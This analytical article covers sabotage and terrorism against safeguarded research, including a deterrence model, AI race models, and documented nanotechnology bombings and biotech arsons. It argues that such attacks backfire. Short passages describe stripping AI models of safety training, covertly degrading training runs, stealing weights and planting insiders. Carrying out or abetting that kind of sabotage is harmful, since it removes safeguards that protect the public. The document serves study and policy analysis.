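# Terrorism and sabotage against safeguarded research on dangerous technologies

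## What counts as an attack on safeguarded research

Safeguarded research is work on a dangerous technology under measures meant to prevent accident, theft or misuse. These measures, called safeguards, include containment, inspection, access control, staff vetting and safety training of AI models. Examples of safeguarded research are the study of lethal viruses in sealed rooms, uranium enrichment at a plant that admits international inspectors, and AI development at a company that trains its models to refuse dangerous requests.

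People and governments have attacked safeguarded work in nanotechnology, biology, nuclear research and, most recently, AI. Some wanted to end the technology, and others wanted to keep a rival from getting it first. These attacks differ from ordinary attacks on industry because the target contains both the dangerous technology and the safeguards against it. Damaging the site may slow the technology, but may also leave it less well guarded or let someone less cautious get ahead.

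Sabotage is deliberate damage or tampering meant to stop, slow or corrupt work, and a state, a group or a single person can commit it. Terrorism is violence by non-state actors meant to advance a political aim by intimidating a wider audience. By this definition, a government that wrecks a rival's machines commits sabotage but not terrorism. A technician who ruins a freezer of samples after losing his job is not committing terrorism either, because he isn't trying to intimidate a wider audience. Lawful criticism, protest, strikes and lawsuits are neither sabotage nor terrorism, even when they stop a project.

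### Stopping the work, breaking its safeguards, stealing its products

An attack can stop the work through fire, broken equipment or frightened staff, and its effect is measured by how many months the project loses. An attack can also break a safeguard while the work continues, for example by disabling an alarm, falsifying an inspection record or removing a model's safety training. This may not delay the project, and the staff may not notice anything until there is an accident.

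Theft, by contrast, may leave the owner's work untouched, but it gives a pathogen sample, fissile material or model weights (the numbers, learned in training, that make up an AI model) to someone who never accepted the safeguards. Stolen weights are especially hard to recover because the owner cannot know how many copies exist.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research and policy agenda, lists theft, sabotage and coercion separately when it proposes a deterrence strategy for the United States. The distinction is useful because a defence against one can make another easier. For example, storing a second copy of a laboratory's data elsewhere protects against loss in a fire but gives thieves another place to steal it from.

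The effect of computer tampering is harder to identify from the outside. An integrity attack is an intrusion that alters data, code or a model rather than copying it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which argues that rival states will hold each other's AI projects at risk, describes hackers who quietly degrade a training run so that the finished AI performs poorly, which slows the work. Similar access to the safety training could leave a capable model without its safeguard, and the owner might not know at first which had happened.

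### Aims and routes

Opposition to the technology itself is the aim that gets the most public attention. Anti-technology extremism is the view that modern technology is an existential threat that justifies violence against it. Lubrano (2025), in *Stop the Machines*, finds this view in movements that are otherwise hostile to one another, including insurrectionary anarchists, eco-extremists and eco-fascists. By his account, the anarchists mostly avoid killing and attack infrastructure, research centres and technology companies, while eco-extremists choose some of the same targets and advocate indiscriminate violence. Many adherents want to hasten the collapse of industrial society, so promising better regulation would do little to satisfy them. Lubrano still calls them a fringe and warns that a heavy-handed response could confirm their story. Abrams (2026), in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence,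 Strengthen Democracy*, argues that AI has turned hostility to technology from an attachment to other ideologies into a worldview of its own. The claim is plausible, but it rests on a handful of recent incidents, in one of which the only immediate clue to motive was a three-word note.

A state that attacks a rival's laboratory usually does so because it fears the rival will develop the technology first, not because it objects to the technology, and it may well run a programme of its own. An employee may attack for an even narrower reason, such as feeling cheated by an employer whose research happens to be dangerous. The risk then comes from what that employee knows about the safeguards.

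Some attackers may want the safeguards to fail. HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* describes Individualists Tending Toward Wildness, a group that first emerged in Mexico, came to treat harm to civilised people as a goal in itself, and expressed support for Covid-19. Supporting a pandemic is very different from trying to attack a containment laboratory. But anyone who holds that view would welcome an accident at one, so the usual assumption that everybody wants the containment to hold would not apply to them.

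Attackers reach their targets by three routes:

- **Physical attack** is force against people, buildings or equipment. The same Mexican group posted bombs to nanotechnology researchers in 2011, and in September 2026, as Wilkins (2026), in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*, reported, about ten people smashed windows and sprayed slogans at the Mila AI institute in Montreal.
- **Recruitment of insiders** turns people with authorised access against the work. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives the hypothetical case of an employee who tampers with training data because a foreign service has planted or extorted him.
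- **Cyber intrusion** reaches the work through its computers, as the Stuxnet program did at Iran's nuclear enrichment plant.

A fence that keeps out a mob does not stop an insider, and an intruder on the network may be in another country. Attribution, or establishing who carried out an attack, is also harder for some routes than for others. Even an attack by a crowd on a city street can be hard to attribute. After the Montreal vandalism, police questioned a woman they had found near the scene, then released her without conditions.

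### When an attacker holds back

In *From Cold War to Long War* (2008), a study for the American research institute RAND, Austin Long gives a common definition of deterrence: the manipulation of an adversary's estimate of the costs and benefits of an action. For a single attack the estimate fits in one line. An attacker holds back when

*p* × *G* < *C* + *q* × *L*

where *p* is the chance of success, *G* the gain from success, *C* the cost of trying, *q* the chance of being caught and *L* the penalty.

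Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it unlikely to succeed, so it mainly affects *p*. Strong doors and backups lower *p*, as does dividing access among several people. These measures often raise *C* too. Deterrence by punishment affects *q* and *L* through detection, attribution and a severe penalty. The Atlantic Council (2021) makes the same distinction for deterrence between states, where punishment has traditionally meant threatening an opponent's population and industry. Nakao's *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment* (2019) presents a formal model in which denial changes the odds that the defender can defeat an attack, and punishment adds to the aggressor's losses.

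Suppose the gain from an attack is 100, the chance of success is 50%, the cost of trying is 10, the chance of capture is 20% and the penalty is 100. The expected gain is 50 and the expected cost is 30, so the attack goes ahead. Better locks that cut the chance of success to 25% would prevent the attack by lowering the expected gain to 25. Even without better locks, detective work that raised the chance of capture to 50% would prevent it by raising the expected cost to 60.

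If the attacker expects to die, the penalty drops out and the right side falls to 10, so the locks deter him only if they reduce his chance of success below 10%. An attacker who wants to be caught, for the sake of a trial and an audience, is even harder to deter. For him *L* is negative, so more efficient police make the attack more attractive.

Long gives two reasons why people came to think terrorists could not be deterred: defenders often cannot find them, or anything they value, to threaten, and many are too committed to fear the threat. He thinks denial, or convincing attackers that they will fail, can still work, especially against small cells that form on their own and might give up if they expect to fail. But nobody can afford to guard against everything, and denial assumes that the attacker cares about the result. HSToday describes the Mexican group as having given up hope of victory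 and come to value violence as an expression of commitment. Better security would do little to deter a group that values the attempt itself.

Every term in the inequality is the attacker's own estimate, so a hidden safeguard may foil an attack but won't deter anyone who doesn't know about it. Fear of loss also distorts these estimates. Long cites experiments in which people took more risks when they faced a loss, and someone who believes that a laboratory is about to end the world expects only loss from leaving it alone.

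Long adds, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, that a threat deters only if people trust that complying will spare them the harm. Applied to protest movements, this is a reason not to penalise people who break no law. Abrams reports that American law enforcement has begun to monitor local opposition to data centres as a possible security threat. If peaceful opponents come under suspicion anyway, they have less to lose by turning violent.

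The same terms apply between states, where the penalty is sanctions or reprisals and the weak point is attribution. *AI Security Priorities* proposes that the United States commit to specific responses to theft of model weights or attacks on AI infrastructure, with the details in a largely classified policy and a vaguer version made public.

### Two teams and a delay

Deterrence theory assumes that the attack should be prevented. Delaying a dangerous technology can raise the risk if it lets a less careful team finish first, though some attackers would argue that delay makes everyone safer. For example, again with invented numbers, a careful team would finish in 4 years with a 5% chance of disaster, and a less careful team would finish in 5 years with a 20% chance. Only the first to finish matters, because that team puts the technology into the world.

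| | Careful team finishes | Less careful team finishes | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | Year 4 | Year 5 | 5% |
| Careful team loses six months | Year 4.5 | Year 5 | 5% |
| Careful team loses two years | Year 6 | Year 5 | 20% |

The two-year delay postpones the technology by one year and makes the disaster four times as likely. The attacker does what he set out to do, but the outcome is worse by his own standard.

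The example holds each team's standards fixed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI in which each team has a capability and chooses its own level of safety, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead in capability divided by the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. Enmity runs from 0, where nobody minds who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

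With a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.8 and the risk is 20%. An attack that halves the lead cuts safety to 0.4 and raises the risk to 60%, although the same team still wins, because the closer rival puts more pressure on the leader. The model is very simple, but *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found something similar: participants who lagged were more likely to choose unsafe development. They were playing a game with no real laboratory at stake, but the result is still a reason to doubt that a careful team would stay as careful after losing two years.

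### Why attacking the careless team would not help

We can't infer from the table that delaying a less careful team would lower the risk in practice. Suppose we reverse the example, so that the less careful team is due to finish in year 4 and the careful team in year 5. A two-year delay to the leader then lowers the risk from 20% to 5% on paper.

An attacker would have to know the order of the teams, the gap between them and the real quality of their safeguards, which an outsider rarely does. Armstrong and colleagues remark that even AI developers, who know their own resources well, have little idea how hard the problem is or which approach will work. An attacker who gets the order wrong produces the outcome in the last row of the table.

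An attack may also cause displacement, in which the work moves to another place, team or country instead of ending. A fire destroys a building, but the knowledge, the money and most of the staff remain. If the careless team's people join a third group that has no safeguards, a 40% chance of disaster and a finish in year 4.5, the attack has doubled the risk. Displaced researchers have many places to go. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Scattering the work may itself do harm. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which fragmentation shifts a fixed pool of industry resources towards speed.

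Attacked teams also have good reason to hide. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, ignorance of everyone's capabilities makes the race safer because no team can see a rival close behind. But they also warn that secrecy hinders trust and agreement. In another model that *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* summarises, Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. For safeguarded research, the harm to cooperation probably matters more than the safety gained from ignorance, since a team in hiding admits no inspectors.

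Retaliation can undo even a successful delay. In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.5, the model's risk was 20%. An attack on the second-place team might widen the lead to 0.5. If enmity stayed at 0.5, the risk would fall to zero. But if the attack raised enmity to 1, safety would drop to 0.5 and the risk would rise to 50%. The stakes are higher between states. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that threats of sabotage would probably slow AI progress without halting it for good, and that they risk military escalation.

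Attacks also put lawful critics at risk. After the alleged firebombing of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's home in April 2026, the head of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, condemned the attack. He told Duffy (2026), in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, that such violence could discredit an overwhelmingly peaceful movement. The sociologist Doug McAdam told her that radical outbursts have historically given moderates more credibility, so the political effect could go either way. But an attacker cannot count on that benefit, and the critics who could be discredited never agreed to the risk. They are often the people who use legal means to press careless teams to adopt safeguards.

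The last objection would hold even if the expected benefits of an attack outweighed its harms. Scientists, assistants and families open the parcels and sleep in the houses that are attacked, and most of them have no say over how fast a technology develops. A successful attack is certain to injure them, for the sake of preventing a disaster that the attacker only guesses will happen, and the attacker answers to nobody if that guess is wrong.

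## Bombs sent to nanotechnology researchers

Theodore Kaczynski, an American former mathematics professor, killed three people and injured 23 with 16 bombs between 1978 and 1995. He believed technology was destroying society, and the Mexican group that later attacked nanotechnology researchers took him as its model. Investigators called him the Unabomber because his early targets were universities and airlines, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When the Unabomber Was Arrested*.

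The three people he killed were the owner of a computer shop, an advertising executive and the president of a forestry association, according to the television network A&E. None was a scientist, but scientists were among the wounded. In June 1993, Charles Epstein, a geneticist who studied Down syndrome, lost three fingers and part of his hearing to one bomb, according to the crime channel Oxygen. Two days later, another bomb badly injured the right hand and eye of David Gelernter, a professor of computer science.

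The FBI did not arrest Kaczynski until 1996. Its task force grew to more than 150 full-time staff, who examined every recovered bomb component and studied the victims' lives in detail. HSToday's *‘Unabomber’ Ted Kaczynski Dies at Age 81* describes these efforts as little help in identifying him. Someone who posts a bomb is far away when it explodes, so the chance of capture (*q* in the earlier inequality) probably stayed low for most of those 17 years, however severe the penalty.

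### The plot against IBM near Zurich

In 2010 three people planned to bomb a nanotechnology centre that IBM was building near Zurich. Police stopped their hired car at a traffic checkpoint on 15 April, about three kilometres from the site. The car contained explosives, other bomb components and 31 handwritten letters, according to *Foiled attack on IBM comes to court* (Office of the Attorney General of Switzerland, 2011). The letters claimed responsibility in the name of the Earth Liberation Front, a label that radical environmentalists use for acts of sabotage.

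In July 2011 the Federal Criminal Court convicted a Swiss-Italian man and an Italian married couple of plotting to destroy the building and of importing, hiding and transporting explosives. Swissinfo's *Eco-terrorists jailed over foiled IBM attack* (2011) reports sentences ranging from just over three years to three years and eight months. The defence had asked for an acquittal, arguing that the evidence did not show how dangerous the explosives were.

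The plot did no damage to the centre, which IBM opened in May 2011, two months before the verdict. The Associated Press (2011) put the centre's cost at $90 million. The prosecutor credited the police, but neither his office's account nor Swissinfo's mentions a tip-off, so chance may have played a part in the arrests.

Sympathisers responded to the arrests with more violence. In late 2010 a letter bomb seriously injured the hand of an employee at the Swiss embassy in Rome, and in March 2011 another injured two women at the offices of the Swiss nuclear agency. The Informal Anarchist Federation, an Italian network, claimed both attacks and took up the cause of the three prisoners. Imprisoning the three would-be bombers kept them away from the laboratory but also gave their supporters a grievance, a risk of deterrence by punishment that better physical security doesn't carry. *Armed Resistance*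 (Phillips, 2012), a report for *Nature*, connects the same current of anarchism with the shooting in May 2012 of Roberto Adinolfi, an Italian nuclear engineer, who survived. His attackers objected to the links between his firm's parent company and nanotechnology.

### The Mexican parcels

Individualists Tending to the Wild (ITS) is the Mexican group mentioned earlier that valued violence as an expression of commitment. English-language reports translate its name in several ways, including "Individuals Tending Towards Savagery". In April 2011 it sent a bomb to Carlos Alberto Camacho Olguín, head of engineering and nanotechnology at the Polytechnic University of the Valley of Mexico, but the bomb wounded a security guard instead. The group sent Camacho a second bomb in May, which the university found before it hurt anyone.

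Other accounts of these two bombs differ. eSchool News, an American education site, gave the target's first name as Oscar and placed him at the National Polytechnic Institute instead. The Skepchick blog post *Nanocyborgs vs Savages* names the same university as Phillips but mentions claims that neither bomb went off. Index on Censorship, which campaigns for free expression, reported that the guard lost an eye. Phillips's version is probably the most reliable, because he had a year to check the story and interviewed Mexican researchers.

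The most serious bombing took place on 8 August 2011 at a campus of the Monterrey Institute of Technology and Higher Education (Monterrey Tec) on the outskirts of Mexico City. Armando Herrera Corral, a computer scientist who directed its technology-transfer centre, received a parcel that appeared to contain an award. He took it to the office of his colleague Alejandro Aceves López, a robotics researcher, where it exploded. Metal pierced one of Aceves's lungs, and doctors could not remove a fragment close to his heart. Herrera had burns to his legs and a burst eardrum. Police said that only part of the explosive had detonated and that the full charge could have destroyed the building.

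Phillips writes that Aceves opened the parcel at Armando Herrera's request. Physics Today's *Unabomber copycat bomb injures Mexican scientists* (2011) quotes an essay by Herrera's brother Gerardo, a physicist, who wrote that Armando opened it himself. Neither victim would discuss the attack with Phillips.

ITS claimed responsibility the next day in a text of about 5,500 words. The claim was credible because police had found a charred copy of a similar text in the debris. Prosecutors also said that the group's description of the bomb matched evidence from the scene, and officials had not yet released those details.

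Also on 9 August, the authorities found a suspicious envelope at the National Polytechnic Institute. Americas Quarterly's *Rogue Group Attacks Nanotechnology in Mexico* describes it as a second explosive device, which the authorities removed and defused. Phillips leaves it out of his list of ITS bombs, so the group's responsibility is less certain here than at Monterrey Tec. The scare also led to false alarms. A bomb squad removed a package from a Mexico City research institute the same day, but it contained books.

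Three more ITS devices followed in 2011. Security checks caught a letter bomb addressed to a nanotechnology researcher at a campus of the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM). In November an incendiary device was found at the Greenpeace office in Mexico City before it went off. In December a package exploded in the hand of a teacher at the Polytechnic University of Pachuca, causing minor burns.

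Phillips therefore counts six devices, of which three exploded and injured four people. At least two of the injured, the guard and Aceves, were not the people ITS had addressed the bombs to. Checking parcels evidently worked, and stricter checks might have prevented the Monterrey Tec explosion, since the April and May bombs had given universities some warning. But checks can move the danger to whoever handles the post, as they may have done in April. Guards and mailroom staff need their own training and equipment to protect professors without being injured in their place.

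### What the group feared and what the laboratories did

ITS's most dramatic fear was "grey goo", a swarm of self-replicating machines that consumes the living world. The idea comes from *Engines of Creation*, a 1986 book by the engineer Eric Drexler. Gizmodo reported that the group cited Drexler and the computer scientist Bill Joy as sources of its beliefs. In practice, nanotechnology researchers manipulate matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, usually to make materials with useful properties. A nanoparticle is a very small piece of material that cannot copy itself, and IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, complained that ITS had confused nanoparticles with self-replicating machines.

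The targets' work was even further from grey goo. Herrera was a computer scientist who helped move university research into industry, and Aceves built robots. Camacho worked in nanotechnology, but eSchool News describes his speciality as tiny electromechanical systems, which are manufactured and do not reproduce.

The group's second fear, "nanocontamination", was better founded. Some nanoparticles may be toxic, and Phillips found that most researchers in the field agreed that parts of their work raised legitimate health and environmental concerns. The ETC Group, a Canadian non-profit that campaigns lawfully for a moratorium on nanotechnology research, argued that scientists had done too few toxicity studies and that no government had rules specifically for nanoscale risks.

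Bombing laboratories would not have produced those studies or rules, and could have delayed them. Miguel Méndez Rojas, who coordinated nanotechnology at the University of the Americas Puebla, worked on cancer treatments and on simple tests of whether nanoparticles are toxic. After the first attacks, he heard a warning that ITS would target campuses outside Mexico City. A bomb in his laboratory would have destroyed some of the safety research that the critics worried was missing.

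ITS's third complaint was control by "the system", and it explains the choice of targets better than either physical danger does. ITS accused universities of training people to help the system achieve total domination, and blamed technology and civilisation as a whole for any environmental disaster. On this view, Herrera's technology-transfer post made him a target regardless of the risks of any particular experiment. ITS also used evidence selectively. Americas Quarterly points out that the group quoted the Nobel laureate Harold Kroto saying that without twentieth-century chemistry there would be no napalm or atomic bomb, but left out his next point, that there would be no computers or mobile phones either.

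More toxicity testing could address the fear of contamination, but not this third complaint. The attack on Greenpeace also suggests that testing would not have satisfied ITS, since the group had criticised Greenpeace for being too soft on environmental issues.

It is less clear why this happened in Mexico. Phillips attributes it to a combination of a government push into nanotechnology that began in 2002, a turn among some anarchists around 2008 towards the view that civilisation must end, and a general climate of violence. Each factor is plausible, but other countries with large nanotechnology programmes and radical movements had no comparable series of bombings, and one campaign is too little evidence to show which factor mattered most.

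### Did ITS kill a nanotechnology scientist?

In *War Against Technology*, an analysis of the current wave of anti-technology violence, Lubrano (2026) states that ITS killed a nanotechnology scientist in Mexico in 2011, but does not name the victim. Nobody died in the bombings that Phillips describes.

Lubrano is almost certainly referring to Ernesto Méndez Salinas, a biotechnologist at UNAM. On 8 November 2011 an attacker shot him several times as he drove through Cuernavaca. The publications listed for him by the UNAM Institute of Biotechnology are about rotaviruses and astroviruses, so "nanotechnology scientist" is the wrong description. Plumas Atómicas, a Mexican news site, includes his death in a list of killings that ITS claimed. The other killings it lists, those of a computing student and a university worker, came later.

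ITS's claim of responsibility is weak. Justice in Mexico (2011), a project that monitors crime and the rule of law, reported a week after the shooting that many people suspected robbery and that the investigation was still open. Business Insider's *Mexican Anarchists Are Blowing Up Scientists And The Government Is Freaked* (2013) reported the group's claim as recent in March 2013, about sixteen months after the death. The article cites no police confirmation and notes that people had until then attributed the killing to general violence or car-jacking.

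ITS had claimed the Monterrey Tec bomb within a day and described the device accurately. It waited over a year to claim the shooting, and Business Insider reports no comparable detail that only the killer could have known. The shooting also differed in method from the parcel bombs of 2011. According to the same report, ITS claimed, again without evidence, to have caused an explosion at the headquarters of the oil company Pemex, which the government blamed on a gas leak. The passage that Business Insider quotes is vaguer than a claim of responsibility and mainly accuses the government of lying. Either way, the group was willing to associate itself with deaths that it may not have caused.

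Murder was also common enough to make a coincidence likely. Justice in Mexico counted three UNAM professors killed within a year. One of them, Yadira Dávila Martínez, worked at the same institute as Méndez Salinas. Her death in August 2011 had already prompted speculation about ITS, although two drug gangs were fighting over Cuernavaca at the time.

One later event makes the claim slightly more plausible. Genetic Literacy Project's *Bomb threat rattles Mexican biotechnology lab* (2013) reported that the same institute received a letter containing explosive material on 11 February 2013, and that federal authorities investigated a possible connection with the earlier letter bombs. A connection would show that ITS was interested in the institute, but it would be weak evidence of who fired the shots in 2011. The killing is best recorded as claimed by ITS but not publicly proved, and it should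 not be added to the bombs' death toll.

### What the bombs changed

The most visible change was in security. Monterrey Tec announced metal detectors, sniffer dogs, vehicle inspections and escorts for visitors. At the University of the Americas Puebla, visitors needed an appointment, went through a 15-minute identity check and walked to their meeting with two guards. Méndez Rojas, who had suggested the task force behind these measures, told Phillips that he now missed some visitors but felt safer. But Mexico's national association of universities warned in 2012 that only a third of campuses had done enough to protect themselves.

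Hoax bomb threats, which took almost no effort to make, added to the disruption. At least ten campuses received them, and it was unclear whether ITS or imitators were responsible. Emergency services and soldiers once rushed to an engineering faculty because a professor had forgotten a briefcase. Hugo Aboites, an education specialist, objected that strict security could create "institutionalized fear" and that universities should not reproduce police control of the population.

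Herrera left his post as director of Monterrey Tec's technology park and became head of postgraduate studies. Phillips does not say why, and changing administrative posts is not the same as leaving the field. Every researcher Phillips interviewed in Mexico insisted that the attacks would not stop their work, although one biotechnologist, whose laboratory had been attacked by arsonists, said she was terrified. Justice in Mexico reported that many UNAM professors had resigned for fear of violence, but it attributed the danger to crime and corruption and did not mention ITS.

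The best available figure is enrolment in Mexican nanotechnology programmes, which Méndez Rojas told Phillips had risen from 500 students in 2011 to 800 in 2012, an increase of 60%. He also thought that established researchers would stay, since changing fields would mean abandoning decades of work and millions in investment. Méndez Rojas has a stake in the subject, and enrolment does not measure how much research is done. Students may also have made their plans before the bombs, and even more might have enrolled without them. But the figures do not support the idea that ITS frightened away large numbers of students.

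It is harder to establish whether funding or scientific output fell. A drop in grants or papers would not by itself implicate ITS, because Mexico's drug wars, which had killed around 55,000 people since 2006, could also have driven researchers away. A rise would not rule out harm either, because nobody can count the experiments that frightened scientists chose not to start or the collaborators abroad who decided not to visit. Researchers in the United States seem to have been less worried. Some of those quoted in Physics Today had not heard of the bombings, and others thought the risk to their own laboratories was tiny.

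Lawful critics of nanotechnology thought the bombs had harmed their cause. Silvia Ribeiro, the ETC Group's Latin America director, condemned the attacks and told Phillips that the bombs were helping the technology's development by reducing the debate to a choice between nanotechnology and the bomb. Some researchers blamed the ETC Group for spreading fear, though one of its main opponents did not accuse it of being responsible for violence.

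The investigation made little visible progress. Physics Today reported in late August 2011 that the bomber or bombers were still at large, and that observers could not tell whether ITS was a group or one person writing as a group. A year later, Phillips reported that intelligence services believed the perpetrators were mainly young and well educated, partly because their texts drew on English works that probably had no Spanish translation. He mentioned no arrests. Matching the claim of responsibility to the Monterrey Tec device had linked the attack to the name ITS, but it did not give police a suspect.

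Lubrano writes that ITS's activity has since declined, after the group claimed 48 attacks across Central and South America. That is the group's own count and could be too high or too low. Business Insider reported that ITS reserved the right to claim attacks months later or never. Official records may not settle the number. In *A Silent Escalation*, Lubrano (2026) notes that no comprehensive global database of anti-technology attacks exists, and that many existing records classify them under other categories, with even Kaczynski often listed as an environmentalist.

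## Arson and intimidation against biology laboratories

The fires set at two university plant laboratories between 1999 and 2001 are far better documented than the Mexican bombs, because American investigators identified everyone they believed had set them. The Earth Liberation Front (ELF), whose name the Zurich plotters later used, claimed both fires. It opposed genetic engineering, which alters an organism's genes directly instead of through breeding.

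The ELF began targeting laboratories late. Its members had already burned a horse rendering plant in Oregon and a ski resort in Colorado, according to Willamette Week's *A New Book Revisits the Oregon Saboteurs Who Set Fires* (2026). Wilson's *Eco-activist Joseph Dibee sentenced for 1990s arson incidents* (2022) reports that prosecutors blame the ELF and the allied Animal Liberation Front for more than $45 million in fire damage between 1995 and 2001. HSToday counts more than 189 attacks by the two movements over three decades, none of them fatal.

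Opponents of engineered crops had mostly pulled up plants, so burning a building was a serious escalation. Andrews's CBS News report *Green Terror* counted 15 raids on crops in a year, most of them on university test plots.

### The Michigan State fire

On 31 December 1999, Marie Mason and Frank Ambrose set fire to Agriculture Hall at Michigan State University. Their target was the Agricultural Biotechnology Support Project, which used American aid money to help poorer countries develop and regulate new crops. Early reports put the damage at $400,000, but the appeal judgment in Mason's case, *United States of America v. Marie Jeanette Mason* (Cole, 2011), gives $1.1 million. Nobody was hurt, though the judges noted that the firefighters faced a substantial risk of injury.

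The ELF's stated reasons appear in *The Elves Were Watching* (2000), from the activist newsletter Earth First! Action Update. The group objected to research on engineered sweet potatoes, corn and other vegetables. It also accused the project of lobbying developing countries to give up their farming methods and depend on companies such as Monsanto, an American seed and chemical firm. The group named Monsanto as a funder, and the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-Biotech Raid Destroys Conventional Crops* also reported that the company had paid for part of the work.

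The attackers were right about the general purpose of the Agricultural Biotechnology Support Project, whose *ABSP Annual Work Plan 1999-2000* lists the commercial use of biotechnology among its goals. The project had completed three years of field tests of engineered potatoes in Egypt and hoped to plant more in Indonesia. But its crop trials also included non-engineered cucumbers, melons and squashes.

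Much of the plan also concerned safeguards. Staff were helping to write a manual for scientists and regulators in developing countries on assessing the risks of engineered crops. They planned to send African officials to courses on the same subject and to consider holding a workshop for the Philippine biosafety committee. The Indonesian potatoes could not be planted until an Indonesian committee and an American one had approved them. Ending this work would have left those countries with fewer officials trained to judge the engineered crops that companies could still have offered them.

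The fire did destroy some of this knowledge. The project's director, Catherine Ives, told Andrews that she had lost every paper she had written on the technology's benefits and risks. Her managers were due to move from several buildings into one set of offices that November. The move was meant to make them more efficient, but a single fire could then have destroyed more of their records.

In The State News' *Group takes credit for second research arson* (2001), Ives said that the project was running again within four to six weeks, although the fire had destroyed the building's fourth floor. This is compatible with her account of losing an irreplaceable personal archive, because crop trials could continue in fields on other continents.

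### The University of Washington fire

On 21 May 2001, five people set fire to the University of Washington's Center for Urban Horticulture in Seattle, ruining its main building, Merrill Hall. Arsonists also attacked a poplar nursery in Oregon the same night, and the Earth Liberation Front (ELF) claimed both attacks.

The intended victim in Seattle was Toby Bradshaw, who studied the genetics of poplar trees. The ELF accused him of releasing mutant genes that would irreversibly harm forests. Bradshaw denied ever engineering a tree, let alone releasing one. He estimated in University of Washington Magazine's *Arsonists destroy Merrill Hall in $4.1 million blaze* that since 1995 he had worked with 80 engineered tissue samples and about 15,000 conventionally bred seedlings.

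A later article, University of Washington Magazine's *Urban Horticulture Center rises from the ashes after arson*, describes the engineered material differently, as about 80 aspen trees that Bradshaw had obtained through a colleague in Oregon and grew elsewhere at the centre. The ELF was right that he had some engineered material, but wrong about his main work. There is no sign that he released any of the material, and doing so would have required state and federal permits. He was also looking for genes that would make plantation trees grow faster, so that they could supply wood and paper in place of natural forests, a result the ELF might have been expected to welcome.

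Bradshaw lost his office and the books he had collected over 22 years, but he had backed up his data elsewhere and expected to resume research within a couple of weeks. He later said that his situation had improved since the fire, while his colleagues' was immensely worse.

The fire wrecked the workspace of 50 staff and students. Sarah Reichard was trying to save the showy stickseed, which grows wild in only one place, in Washington's Cascade mountains. A few weeks before the fire, her team had taken 100 cuttings. Only seven survived, which set the programme back a year. The university estimated that the fire had destroyed about a quarter of the world's supply of the plant. Other researchers lost slides documenting how life returned to Mount St. Helens after its 1980 eruption. The library closed for seven months, with about 15% of its collection beyond repair.

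The attack did the most harm to work that could not be copied, whether or not the attackers objected to it. Bradshaw could restore his files from a backup, but backing up a rare plant requires a second living collection in another building, and the stickseed was so scarce that even 100 cuttings were a large share of the species.

The arsonists had not meant to kill anything. In Crosscut's *ELF members gained nothing by the UW arson* (2008), a former staff member remembered finding the centre's pet snakes in boxes under a tree, away from the flames. But luck had a lot to do with the absence of deaths. Students often worked and slept in the building overnight, according to prosecutors quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Oakland Woman Sentenced to Six Years in Prison for 2001 Arson* (2008). Bradshaw watched firefighters stand on the metal roof while flames came through holes in it.

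The fire did more than $6 million in damage. Within days, the university's president, Richard McCormick, promised that the arson would not deter its research, and the state legislature soon provided $4.1 million. The university rebuilt the centre for about $7 million.

Activists who pulled up crops made similar mistakes. The Los Angeles Times reported that one raid ruined conventional varieties kept by farmers, a study of how corn evolved, and native Californian plants grown for biodiversity research. An engineered plant often looks like a conventional one, so an attacker who relies on a researcher's reputation or a sign on a field can easily pick the wrong target.

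Burning even a perfectly chosen target might have made little difference to policy. Bradshaw pointed out that politicians and voters decide how a country manages its forests, and that burning his laboratory could not set back commercial forestry. He was not a neutral judge, but his quick return to work supports his point.

### How investigators found the arsonists

The main break in the Michigan case came from discarded trash in March 2007, more than seven years after the fire. A business owner near Detroit was looking through a bin for scrap cardboard when he found gas masks, maps, photographs of arson and anti-government writings, and he called the police. The bin also contained Ambrose's financial records and e-mails, as HeraldNet's *Trash was big break in eco-terror case* reports.

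The FBI had watched Ambrose in 2003, and a grand jury had demanded fingerprints and DNA from him and Mason, but prosecutors had charged neither. After the discovery, Ambrose became an informant. He recorded phone calls with Mason, by then his ex-wife, and travelled to other states to record other suspects, according to The State News' *Man charged in 1999 arson sentenced to 9 years in prison* (2008).

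Investigators also solved the Washington case with help from former members. Jennifer Kolar and Lacey Phillabaum admitted taking part in the fire and independently named Briana Waters as the lookout. Car-hire, telephone and bank records supported their testimony. The cell's leader, William Rodgers, killed himself in jail in December 2005 while awaiting trial. Justin Solondz, who had built the firebombs, was abroad when he learned of the arrests and stayed there under a false name. The Chinese authorities arrested him on a drugs charge in 2009, and he returned to the United States in FBI custody in 2011, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Last Defendant Arrested In Uw Horticulure Center Arson Sentenced To Prison* (2012).

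| Person | Fire | Prison term | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Mason | Michigan State | 21 years 10 months | Pleaded guilty; admitted 12 earlier acts of destruction |
| Frank Ambrose | Michigan State | 9 years | Became an FBI informant |
| Justin Solondz | Washington | 7 years | Pleaded guilty after years abroad |
| Jennifer Kolar | Washington and other fires | 5 years | Testified against Waters |
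| Briana Waters | Washington | 4 years | Pleaded guilty after winning an appeal |
| Lacey Phillabaum | Washington | 3 years | Testified against Waters |

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Michigan State University Eco-Terrorist Gets 21 Years and 10 Months* (2009), two other people were sentenced for helping to cover up the Michigan fire, one to 14 months in prison and the other to two years' probation.

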